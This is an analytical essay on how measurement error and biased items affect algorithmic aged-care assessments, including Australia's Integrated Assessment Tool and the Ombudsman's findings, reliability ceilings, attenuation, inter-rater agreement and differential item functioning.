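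The same documents state that assessors cannot override the result for First Nations people but should consider the culturally appropriate instruments within the IAT. One of these, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, is also one of the two cognition tests that assessors seldom used in the first half of the 2023 trial. The department was therefore relying on this instrument to make up for the lost discretion when it had little trial data on how well it worked.

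### The government's case

The department argues that because aged care money is finite, the system should share it consistently and equitably, which means that people with similar characteristics and functional needs should receive the same funding. An assessor who moves a sympathetic client up a level may be kind to that client but unfair to someone with the same needs and a stricter assessor. The worry is realistic, since patients' hours in Ontario depended on where they lived before the province had the Personal Support Algorithm.

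The department also denies removing clinical judgement. Assessors use their judgement when they choose instruments and answer the questions, and then work with the person on a support plan. Anyone who disagrees with the result can ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision.

This is a serious case, and a critic who favours discretion has to explain how discretion would avoid the old inconsistencies. But the case has two weaknesses. First, a fixed rule treats people with the same answers alike, even though their needs can differ. Second, if the rule underestimates the needs caused by a rare illness, it will do so for everyone who has it. A ban on overrides removes some random error, which comes from differences between assessors, but it also removes one way to correct this systematic error.

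The other weakness is that assessors may still use discretion. An assessor who thinks a client belongs at Level 4 but can't say so directly may slightly underrate the client's mobility. If many assessors did this, the department would lose consistency without noticing, and the inaccurate ratings would distort the records it uses to revise the algorithm. No published figures show whether this happens.

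### Complaints, reviews and a bill

Opposition grew during 2026. In *Crossbench to Rae* (2026), a letter of 20 February, independent and minor-party politicians complained to the aged care minister, Sam Rae, that the tool vastly overestimated the support some people required and underestimated it for others. If they are right, raising everyone's funding would not fix the problem, because the tool errs in both directions. Senator Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had asked for more support. The disease can take away a person's strength within months, so an assessment of what they can do today may soon be out of date.

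Individual cases can show that an algorithm sometimes makes mistakes, but not how often. The numbers on reviews look more useful. Aged Care Guide reports 989 review requests under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old one. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of the new requests. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. The other 65 have no reported outcome.

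Of the 224 decisions that the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. This proportion is high, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are likely to be those with the strongest grounds, and anyone who received too much funding had no reason to ask. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, fewer than one person in 100 requested a review. The figures also don't include the reasons for the changes. Since the Rules prescribe the level for each set of answers, a reviewer may often have corrected an assessor's answer and let the algorithm produce a new result, which would be evidence of errors in the ratings rather than in the rules.

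Official bodies also raised concerns. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the IAT among the reasons the programme was not yet helping people stay at home as intended, along with long waits and the structure of co-payments.

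That inquiry's terms of reference, in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025), cover much more than the algorithm, including prices, co-payments and the effects on hospitals and care homes. The Senate referred the inquiry to the committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the programme began, with a report due on 24 November 2026.

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion. According to HelloCare (2026), it would let assessors change a result that was inaccurate in their clinical judgement, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle people assessed since November 2025 to seek a reassessment. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has passed a bill of this kind and that the government is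 blocking it in the House of Representatives.

### What the Ombudsman examined

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted at the time that the inquiry concerned the complaints and not the algorithm itself.

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* summarises the findings. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government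 used averaged income data to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Under the first, agencies that automate decisions should explain them in plain language, offer people a way to have them reviewed, and publish the rules and algorithms they use. The second was to give an oversight body the job of auditing such systems.

The Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box" without more transparency. A year earlier, the official who wrote the internal email had said it was not a black box and that outside experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the department's staff could follow every step of the calculation while people outside could not see the equations in the third layer. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. EconoTimes reports that the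 Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether independent specialists could recreate people's results from it.

The Ombudsman replied that the 22,000 trial assessments and the consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This is a practical example of Messick's point, since the department was citing evidence from one use to support a different one.

The Ombudsman's findings are about authority, explanation and oversight, and they would stand even if the algorithm were highly accurate. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. The report therefore doesn't prove that the tool misjudges people's needs, and the lack of a measured error rate shouldn't be taken as reassurance that it judges them correctly.

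The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who make the final decision replace the algorithm's result when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

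### An earlier case in Arkansas

A similar change took place in the US state of Arkansas, where nurses once used their own judgement to set hours of home help for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state began setting them with a rule-based algorithm that sorted people into Resource Utilization Groups, the same family of systems as the RUG-III/HC. Several people with severe disabilities sued after the algorithm cut their hours.

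In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the plaintiffs were likely to show that the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. Like the Ombudsman's report, the ruling was about procedure, and the court did not have to decide whether the groups measured need well. Legal challenges can force an agency to explain an algorithm or stop using it, but they often leave its validity untested.

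### Overrides have errors too

Assessors make mistakes, although supporters of human override tend to describe the cases in which an assessor spots an obvious one. Those who scored Scotland's Indicator of Relative Need agreed only moderately on which category to assign, and assessors who are allowed to depart from the rules have more room to disagree. Some may also be influenced by a persistent family or by their employer's budget.

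Psychologists have studied this problem since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But people tend to see such exceptions too often. Researchers could check both kinds of prediction against outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered. Nobody has such a record of need, so the formulas' advantage may not carry over to setting hours of care.

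Whether overrides help depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Let e be the share of its results that are wrong, c the share of those that assessors put right, and f the share of correct results that they wrongly change. The share of wrong results after overrides is

e(1 − c) + f(1 − e).

Suppose assessors correct 60% of the algorithm's wrong results but also make 10% of its correct results wrong. If the algorithm is wrong for 10% of people, overrides raise the error rate to 13%. If it is wrong for 30%, they lower it to 19%. Overrides break even when the algorithm is wrong for about 14% of people. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so it understates the benefit of overrides if assessors mostly catch the worst ones. The argument over the IAT is hard to settle because it depends on the algorithm's error rate, which the Ombudsman did not measure.

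Records of overrides could supply some of the missing evidence. The department's system asks an assessor who overrides a result to give a reason. If it kept similar records before November 2025, when assessors could still change home support levels, analysts could look for several patterns:

- **By condition.** If assessors who don't work together keep raising the level for people with motor neurone disease, the rules probably leave out something about that disease.
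- **By assessor.** If some assessors override 2% of results and others 30%, for similar clients, much of the difference reflects the assessors and not the clients' needs.
- **By direction.** If nearly all overrides go up, either the algorithm is too strict or assessors are too generous. A second assessor who judged the same cases without seeing the first result could help to tell these apart.

Later events are a less reliable guide. If people whose level an assessor raised fall less often, the extra help may have prevented falls, or the assessor may have picked people who were less likely to fall. To separate these explanations, the department could let a randomly chosen group of assessors override results for a year and compare their clients with the other assessors' clients.

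A cheaper method would not require changing the current law. Assessors could record the level they would have chosen before they see the algorithm's result, even though their choice would have no effect. The department could then send a random sample of the disagreements, and some of the agreements, to a panel that did not know which level came from the assessor and which from the algorithm. The exceptional-circumstances route can't replace this because it will produce records only of unusual cases, and the department also needs to know how well the algorithm does on ordinary ones.

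## How much unreliable scores limit and distort a model

When a model is trained on thousands of scores, random errors in the target mostly need no correction, because errors that are as often too high as too low cancel out in a large enough dataset. Random errors in the model's inputs do need correction, and no amount of training data helps a person whose own score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off.

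### Errors in the target

Many models that predict a number learn by minimising squared error, which means that training penalises each prediction by the square of its distance from the recorded value. For people with identical records, the prediction with the smallest total penalty is their average score, which has two parts:

average score = average true score + average random error.

The second part shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. In the running example, errors have a standard deviation of 5, so the average error is typically about half a point among 100 people with identical records and a twentieth of a point among 10,000. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) applies the same reasoning to essay marking and argues that a model that learns from raters' marks by minimising squared error is in effect learning to predict the true scores.

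A model can therefore come closer to people's true scores than the assessors who supplied its training data. In the running example, a single assessment typically misses the true score by 5 points. A model that typically misses by 4 is more accurate, even though every score in its training data contained an error.

This works only if the errors average zero among people with the same records. They don't if assessors misjudge one group more than another, or near the end of a scale, where errors can go in only one direction. Some targets also turn random error into systematic error, such as a yes or no for whether each score reaches 60. In the running example, about 15.9% of people have a true need of 60 or more, but 18.6% have scores that high. More people have a true need just below 60 than just above it, so errors move more people over the threshold than under it. More data would make the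 model's estimates more precise but would not correct this overestimate.

### Errors in the inputs

Scores also serve as inputs, for instance when an agency uses an assessment to predict how many hours of help someone will need. Suppose each extra point of need calls for half an hour more help a week. With error-free scores, an analyst would find a slope of 0.5. With the observed scores, the best-fitting slope is their covariance with hours divided by their variance:

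(0.5 × 100) / 125 = 0.4.

Random errors spread the scores out but don't change how much help anyone needs, so the same range of hours covers a wider range of scores. The slope shrinks by a factor of 100/125, which is the reliability of the scores. Statisticians call this attenuation. A person whose true need is 70 needs 10 hours more than the average client, but the model predicts only 8 more on average. For a person whose true need is 30, it predicts 2 hours too many on average.

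The number of people doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger dataset leaves the slope at 0.4. A more flexible model doesn't help either. The astronomer Yuan-Sen Ting faces the same problem when estimating what stars are made of from noisy measurements of their light. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on simulated data with noisy inputs. When the errors were as large as the true spread of the inputs, the predictions covered about half of the range they should have, as they did with linear regression. When the errors were a third as large, the predictions covered about 90%. Penalising large weights, a common way to stop a network from fitting noise, made no difference.

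Whether the flatter slope is a mistake depends on the question. For someone with an observed score of 70, the best estimate of the true score is

50 + 0.8 × (70 − 50) = 66.

More people have a true need of 66 than of 74, so a score of 70 comes more often from someone at 66 with an error of +4 than from someone at 74 with an error of −4. As a result, people who score 70 need 8 extra hours on average, as the model predicts, while people whose true need is 70 require 10. An agency can confirm that the predictions are right on average for people with the same score, but it can't group people by true need, so it won't notice that the model predicts too few hours for those who need the most.

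Ting's correction treats each person's true input as an unknown and estimates it along with the network's weights. In simulations with one input and errors half as large as the true spread, as in the running example, the corrected predictions covered 94% to 98% of the true range, where an ordinary model would cover 80%. The analyst has to know how large the errors are, because a wrong figure leads to too much or too little correction. If the agency has only one noisy score per person, a corrected model with a slope near 0.5 would predict almost 10 extra hours for everyone who scores 70, although they need 8 on average. The correction is therefore better suited to studying how need relates to hours than to setting one person's hours.

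Attenuation causes more trouble when the reliability of the inputs changes after training. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) simulated clinical models whose inputs were more or less precise in development than in later use. The mismatch could distort predicted risks so badly that a model was no longer clinically useful. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* also identifies this mismatch as one reason models perform worse than expected in practice.

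For example, an agency might develop its model on scores from careful research nurses, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, and then use it with scores from hurried staff, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. Reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The model still estimates a true need of 66 from a score of 70, but the best estimate is now 60. It will overestimate need among people with high scores and underestimate it among people with low ones.

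Predicted scores can cause attenuation too. For example, a researcher may use an agency's predicted scores for people nobody has visited to study whether need leads to falls. According to *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), the estimated effect shrinks by the same ratio of true variance to total variance if the prediction errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores.

### A ceiling on measured accuracy

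Analysts usually test a model by comparing its predictions with recorded scores, and the errors in those scores limit how accurate any model can appear. Imagine a perfect model that predicts everyone's true score. Its correlation with the observed scores is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance is just the variance of the true scores, which is 100:

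correlation = 100 / (10 × 11.18) = 0.894.

In general, the highest possible correlation between a model's predictions and observed scores is the square root of the scores' reliability. If the reliability is 0.8, this ceiling is √0.8 = 0.894. A model's measured correlation is its correlation with the true scores multiplied by this ceiling, so predictions that correlate 0.80 with true scores will correlate about 0.72 with observed scores.

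The ceiling matters little for the most reliable instruments. The ceiling is 0.97 at a reliability of 0.95, the median that Nishiyama and colleagues cite for the total FIM score, but only 0.71 at a reliability of 0.5.

Uto proves this result for essay marking and uses it to judge existing models. Researchers in that field measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is close to a correlation when both sets of marks have the same average and spread. Uto calculates two ceilings on agreement for models tested against the average of two raters' marks. The theoretical ceiling is the agreement expected from a model that predicts true scores perfectly, and the human-like ceiling is the agreement expected from a model whose errors are as large as one rater's.

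| | Eight essay tasks (ASAP) | Six traits of learners' essays (ELLIPSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Standard language model (BERT) | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |

The stronger models' results aren't strictly comparable, because their developers prepared the data differently. Still, the results are well above the agreement between two raters, which researchers have often treated as the most a model could achieve. That limit is too low because both raters' scores contain random errors, which a model need not make. In the running example, two assessors' scores correlate 0.80 with each other, but a perfect model would correlate 0.89 with one assessor's scores and 0.94 with the average of both. If a care agency's model agrees with assessors as well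 as they agree with each other, the agency may still be able to improve it.

Uto's ceilings assume that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters share a bias, averaging their marks doesn't remove it, and a model that predicts true scores has a lower ceiling than the formula gives. A model that copied the bias could then do better on the test than one that predicted the true scores.

Noise in the target also makes learning harder, an effect that is easy to confuse with the ceiling. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) added random noise to people's ability scores and predicted those scores from brain scans. On average, each 0.2 drop in reliability cut the share of variance explained (R²) by about 25%. For a test of overall cognition in 550 people, R² fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as reliability fell from about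 0.9 to about 0.6. The ceiling alone would have lowered R² to about 0.15, so the rest of the drop probably came from poorer learning.

Gell and colleagues conclude that only highly reliable targets benefit fully from larger samples. When they predicted age in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, a sample of 652 people gave an R² of 0.15 when the reliability of the ages was 0.81. The full sample, several times as large, gave 0.14 when the reliability was 0.49. But both R² values measure how well the models predicted the noisy ages. Dividing each by its reliability gives an estimate for the real ages, 0.19 for the small sample and 0.29 for the full one. The larger, noisier sample probably produced the better model, as the argument about averaging would suggest, even though its uncorrected R², the usual measure of accuracy, was slightly lower.

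### Telling a weak model from weak data

When a model performs poorly, an agency needs to know whether to improve the model or the records. Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026), in *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, propose an audit to separate the model's limits from those of the records. They measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of cases that a model identifies and the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out. Guessing gives 0.5. The ceiling is the best balanced accuracy that any model could reach with the recorded variables, so a better model could gain at most the difference between the current model's score and the ceiling.

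The researchers estimate the ceiling from a model's predicted probabilities for people it was not trained on, after weighting cases and non-cases equally. The further these probabilities are from 50%, the better the variables distinguish cases from non-cases and the higher the ceiling. They applied the audit to three American datasets, and in each the best model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

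| Dataset | Outcome | Records | Estimated ceiling | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays of people with diabetes | Readmission | 99,343 | 0.6225 | 0.6223 |
| Telephone health survey (BRFSS) | Diabetes | 253,680 | 0.7522 | 0.7518 |
| Health survey with examinations (NHANES) | High long-term blood sugar | 10,219 | 0.7623 | 0.7541 |

Taken at face value, these results mean that a better model would bring almost no improvement, but adding different information could bring more. In the examination survey, the ceiling was 0.711 with questionnaire answers alone, 0.715 with physical and laboratory measurements alone, and 0.762 with both.

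The small gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Even a crude model's accuracy will match the ceiling calculated from its own probabilities if those probabilities are right on average. On the readmission data, for example, logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.602 and its probabilities gave a ceiling of 0.606, but gradient boosting reached 0.622. Chowdhury and colleagues reply that other models showed large gaps. However, the neural networks with the largest gaps ranked people almost as well as gradient boosting and mainly went wrong at the cut-off.

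The two surveys provide more convincing evidence, because four different methods gave ceilings within 0.009 of each other on one and 0.020 on the other. On the readmission data, the ceilings ranged from 0.567 to 0.623, and the researchers treat their estimate as a lower bound because it was still rising as they added training data. The ceilings for all three datasets concern only the outcome as recorded.

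Chowdhury and colleagues also give a law for how much repeated measurement would help. If one score has reliability ρ, the average of m independent scores has reliability

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the running example, reliability rises from 0.80 with one assessment to 0.89 with two and 0.94 with four. The law converts reliability into balanced accuracy. For example, if error-free scores would allow 95%, one score with a reliability of 0.6 would allow 90%, the average of two such scores 92% and the average of four 94%. The researchers did not test this law on the three datasets. It assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent between measurements. In care, independence is the more doubtful assumption, because some people understate their difficulties to every assessor.

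### Small errors at a cut-off

An error of two or three points hardly affects a correlation, but it can decide whether someone gets help. In the running example, a person whose true need is 62 misses the cut-off of 60 if the error in her score is below −2, which has a probability of 0.34. Averaging two independent assessments reduces this probability to 0.29, and averaging four reduces it to 0.21.

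Among 1,000 people, about 159 have a true need of 60 or more, but 35 of them score below 60. Another 61 people score 60 or more although their true need is lower. So even with a reliability of 0.8, a cutoff of 60 excludes about a fifth of the people who should qualify, and about a third of those who qualify have a true need below 60.

The agency could apply the cut-off to the best estimate of each person's true score instead of the score itself. A woman who scores 62 would then no longer qualify, because her best estimate is 59.6, and the effective cut-off would rise to 62.5. Fewer people would qualify by mistake, but more people who need high support would be refused it, and the agency can't use statistics to decide which mistake is worse.

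Using a model's predictions as scores makes the problem worse. Predictions vary less than the quantity they predict, because a model that uses information about only part of what determines a person's need has to predict closer to the average. If a well-calibrated model explained half of the variance in true need, its predictions would have a standard deviation of 7.1 instead of 10. Only about 8% of people would have a prediction of 60 or more, though 16% have a true need that high. An agency that kept the same cut-off would halve the number of people who qualify, even though the model was right on average at every predicted value.

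### Pairs of assessors in Australian care homes

Some of the best recent evidence on the reliability of real assessments comes from Australia's care homes, where funding for each resident depends on the Australian National Aged Care Classification (AN-ACC). In August and September 2025, 292 assessors worked in pairs, and both members of each pair rated the same resident. The consultancy EY analysed 1,693 of these paired assessments in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *AN-ACC Inter-rater Reliability Analysis* (2026).

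| What the pair rated | Possible values | Same result | Exact kappa | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding class | 11 funding weights | 87.5% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Mobility | 17 | 82.6% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cognition | 31 | 56.5% | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Motor function | 73 | 61.8% | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Behaviour | 16 | 79.1% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The correlations on all six scales that assessors used were between 0.97 and 0.99, but the exact kappa for cognition was 0.54. Exact kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts a one-point difference as complete disagreement. The cognition scale runs from 5 to 35, so two careful assessors will often differ by a point, and the average difference was 0.87 points. Weighted kappa was higher, at 0.91, because it counts near misses as partial agreement.

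A correlation is an even more lenient measure. It shows whether the two assessors put residents in a similar order with similar spacing, so it would stay the same if one assessor scored every resident 3 points higher. The wide range of residents, from people who think clearly to people with severe dementia, also raises the correlation, because a one-point disagreement between assessors is tiny compared with the differences between residents.

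Assessors agreed on the funding class more often than on cognition because the classification groups scores. For instance, its first step sorts the 17 possible mobility scores into three categories, and assessors chose the same category for 97.8% of residents. Most small differences in score don't change the category, but a one-point difference at a boundary can change the class.

Those changes can be expensive. The root-mean-square difference in funding was A$13.47 a day across all pairs, including those that agreed. Only one pair in eight disagreed about the class, so by the same measure the difference among those pairs was about A$38 a day, or nearly A$14,000 a year.

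If the assessors' errors were independent, the correlation between their scores would equal the reliability, and the highest correlation a model's predictions could have with the cognition scores would be √0.98, or 0.99. But the assessors almost certainly shared some errors, because they visited on the same day, read the same records and, where appropriate, spoke to the resident and staff together. If the resident had slept badly or the care notes were out of date, both scores would be off in the same direction.

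Suppose that in the running example, 15 of the 25 units of error variance come from how the person is that day and 10 come from the assessor. Two assessors who see the person on the same day share the 15 units, so their scores correlate at (100 + 15)/125 = 0.92. If they saw the person on different days, their scores would correlate at 0.80. An analyst who used 0.92 as the reliability would set the ceiling at 0.96 instead of 0.89.

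Both members of each pair also worked for the same organisation, so any habits they both learned there would count as agreement. At one of the ten organisations, the pairs agreed perfectly on the funding class and four of the scales, including the motor scale with its 73 possible values. Across all organisations, pairs gave the same motor score only 62% of the time. EY doesn't explain the perfect result, but it is hard to believe that people working independently would produce it. At two other organisations, pairs gave the same cognition score only 20% to 40% of the time.

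The design suits the study's purpose, which was to check whether assessors apply the rules consistently when they have the same information. EY cautions that agreement on a class doesn't make it correct. For example, two assessors who both mistake a resident's deafness for confusion can agree on the wrong class.

### Language models that exaggerate links between scales

Unreliable scores also make it harder to judge data that language models generate. Random error weakens the correlation between two scales, just as it flattens a slope. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two scales correlate at 0.4 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

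Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models 816 people's answers to a 20-item personality questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers on nine other psychological scales. In the predicted answers, the scales correlated with one another in much the same pattern as in the human data, but more strongly. Every model they tested exaggerated the correlations to some degree. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they were about 1.42 times as large as the human ones.

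The researchers attribute this to noise in the human answers. They argue that people misread questions or answer carelessly, while a language model answers as a consistent person would. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) averaged 0.87 for models and 0.75 for people. When the researchers added random noise to one model's answers, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.12. Keeping only the 309 people who had not rushed strengthened the human correlations by only about 8%. The models that exaggerated most also predicted individual people best, which fits the researchers' explanation.

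Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, corrected the human correlations for unreliability and still found ratios between 1.19 and 1.39 among model versions with at least 7 billion parameters. If noise in the human answers were the whole explanation, the corrected ratio should have been about 1. They tested 14 versions of two open model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, using the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven scales. Each scale in turn supplied the information that the models received.

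This result depends heavily on the estimates of reliability. In the example above, reliabilities of 0.5 instead of 0.8 would raise the corrected human correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. A language model that produced a correlation of 0.6 would then be understating the link, not exaggerating it. Hsu and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their own data:

| Scales compared | Number of pairs | Corrected ratio |
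|---|---|---|
| Seven whole scales | 21 | 1.19–1.39 |
| All 16 subscales | 116–120 | 0.62–0.92 |
| 9 subscales with reliability of at least 0.70 | 36 | 0.80–1.05 |
| 5 subscales with reliability of at least 0.80 | 10 | 1.22–1.36 |

They give good reasons to distrust the second row. Some subscales have only two items, which makes Cronbach's alpha unstable and probably too low, so the correction raises the human correlations too much. But the third row uses a common standard for acceptable reliability and shows no clear exaggeration. The whole scales are also flawed, since some combine different traits, such as positive and negative mood, into one score. The exaggeration may well be real, but 10 pairs of subscales and 21 pairs of whole scales are weak evidence that it goes beyond filtering out noise.

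Neither study involved care assessments, and newer models may behave differently. The possibility still matters to an agency that uses a language model to fill in missing assessment items. If the model treats washing, walking and memory as more closely linked than they are, it will do worst with people who have an unusual combination of abilities. A woman with severe dementia might get a memory score that is too good because she walks well. Her completed assessment would also look more consistent than one by a human assessor, and an analyst who judged reliability by internal consistency would take this as a sign of quality.

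## Whether group differences in item behaviour carry into predictions

Differential item functioning (DIF) shifts a whole group's ratings in one direction, so it doesn't cancel out over thousands of training records as random errors in a target mostly do. Researchers have found DIF in many daily-living scales, often in several items at once, though it frequently changes total scores very little. Whether a model learns the bias depends on which scores it is trained on and how much its inputs reveal about a person's group.

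### How to detect DIF

If more men than women get the rating "needs help with meals", the men may simply be frailer. To rule this out, analysts compare men and women with the same overall level of need. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes two standard methods. One of them, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts people into bands by total score. Suppose an agency has 100 men and 100 women in each of two bands. In the lower band, 20 men and 10 women need help with meals. In the higher band, 60 men and 40 women do. The odds of needing help are 2.25 times as high for men in both bands, so the common odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning (DIF).

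Logistic regression uses the score itself instead of bands:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

P is the probability that a person needs help with the item, s is the score used for matching, and g is 1 for men and 0 for women. The analyst fits the equation with s alone, then adds g, then adds the product sg. If adding g improves the fit, the item has uniform DIF, meaning the odds of needing help differ between men and women by the same factor at every level of need. If adding the product improves the fit further, the DIF is non-uniform, and the difference between men and women depends on their level of need.

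Item response theory replaces the score with the latent level of need, θ. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of detection methods, describes a two-parameter model in which each group can have its own slope and intercept. If the log odds are aθ + d for women and (a + α)θ + d + δ for men, the difference between them is δ + αθ. The DIF is uniform if α is 0 and δ is not. The table shows invented figures for the meals item, with a = 1, d = −1 and δ = 1. For non-uniform DIF, α is −0.5.

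| Level of need (θ) | Women needing help | Men, uniform DIF | Men, non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% | 82% |

Non-uniform DIF could arise because a man who never learned to cook gets the same rating whether or not he is frail, so the item tracks his need less closely. As the review points out, non-uniform curves needn't cross within the range that matters. In the last column, the curves for men and women cross at θ = 2. If θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about 2% of people are above 2, and the item overstates need for men below that point.

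Analysts also need to know whether a difference is large enough to matter. A likelihood-ratio test compares a model that gives both groups the same item parameters with one that lets them differ:

G² = 2 ln(Lᵥ / L꜀),

where Lᵥ is the likelihood of the data when the parameters can vary and L꜀ is the likelihood when they can't. With thousands of people, even a trivial difference passes this test, so many researchers also set a minimum size. In *Validation of the Chinese version of the resilience scale for the oldest-old*, for instance, an item counted as having gender DIF only if adding gender raised a measure of fit (McFadden's pseudo-R²) by more than 0.02.

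### When the matching goes wrong

All these methods depend on matching people who have the same level of need, and the total score does this imperfectly because it includes the suspect item. If the meals item adds a point to men's totals, a man who scores 6 has slightly less need than a woman who scores 6. Comparing them will understate the DIF in the meals item and make the washing item seem to understate men's need, even if the washing item works perfectly. Analysts therefore match on anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. As with any measurement model, they can't use the ratings alone to confirm that assumption or detect an error that affects every item equally.

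Matching can also go wrong when the score leaves out part of the construct. *Generalisability of the Barthel Index and the Functional Independence Measure* (Caronni and Scarano, 2024) gives an example with a five-item Barthel index covering transfers, bathing, toilet use, stairs and mobility. A stroke patient with weakness on one side and a patient with paralysed legs after a spinal cord injury both score 3. The patient with the spinal injury eats independently, but the stroke patient needs help cutting food and has a modified diet. A test that matched them on the five items would find DIF in feeding.

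In this case the feeding item records a real part of disability that the short scale omits, so an analyst who removed it or adjusted for the DIF would make the stroke patient seem less disabled than they are. Caronni and Scarano contrast this with dressing the lower body, which earlier research found harder for people with multiple sclerosis than for stroke patients with the same overall disability. They suggest that multiple sclerosis more often affects both legs, so the item partly measures leg weakness and stiffness. A DIF test can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to consider what the item measures.

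### Men who have never cooked

In *Proposition of a corrected measure of the Lawton instrumental activities of daily living score*, Dufournet, Moutet and colleagues (2021) studied the cooking problem in 2,391 patients at French memory clinics. The Lawton scale gives one point for each of eight activities a person can manage, so higher scores mean more independence. The researchers added the answer "has never done" to each item. Among the men, 33% had never prepared meals, 61% had never done laundry and 26% had never done housework. Fewer than 1% of women gave any of these answers.

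The usual score counts an activity that someone has never done as one they can't do. The researchers instead rescaled the score to the activities each person had done at some point:

corrected score = 8 × usual score / (8 − a),

where a is the number of activities the person has never done. A man who never did laundry but manages the other seven activities goes from 7 to 8. The correction raised men's average score from 3.49 to 4.26 and women's from 4.72 to 4.82, which cut the gap between them from 1.23 points to 0.56.

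Even so, the agreement between the usual and corrected scores was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The coefficient stayed high because patients differed widely from one another, as in the paired assessments from Australian care homes, even though the correction changed the average man's score by three quarters of a point. An agency that relied on the coefficient would conclude that the correction hardly mattered.

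Dufournet and colleagues didn't match men and women on a separate measure of ability, so this wasn't a formal DIF test. Their formula also assumes that a man would manage laundry about as well as he manages everything else. Whether the correction is right depends on the construct. A memory clinic wants to know what a patient has lost through illness, and a man who never cooked hasn't lost the ability to cook. But a home care agency wants to know what help he needs now. If his wife used to cook and has just died, he needs help with meals, so the uncorrected item is more accurate.

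### Common in items, often small in totals

Daily-living items have shown DIF in several large surveys. *Dimensionality and invariance of ADL, IADL, BI-M2/WG-SS, and GALI in large surveys* reports DIF by gender, age and social position in French surveys from 2008 to 2014. The answers also fitted poorly with the assumption that each scale measures a single quantity. In the Netherlands, *Rasch analysis reveals comparative analyses of activities* tested a 15-item scale on 21,926 older people living at home and 2,458 in residential care, and several items showed DIF by gender or age.

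Whether differential item functioning (DIF) biases the total score depends partly on which items the scale includes. In 2010, Mitchell LaPlante analysed a household survey of 25,470 people and found that age-related DIF biased the usual scale of basic tasks but balanced out in a broader scale that also covered instrumental tasks. In 2012, Kitty Chan and colleagues compared American, English and continental European surveys of older people. The American and European items worked alike, but 6 of the 11 English items showed meaningful DIF, which distorted total scores mainly among people with greater disability.

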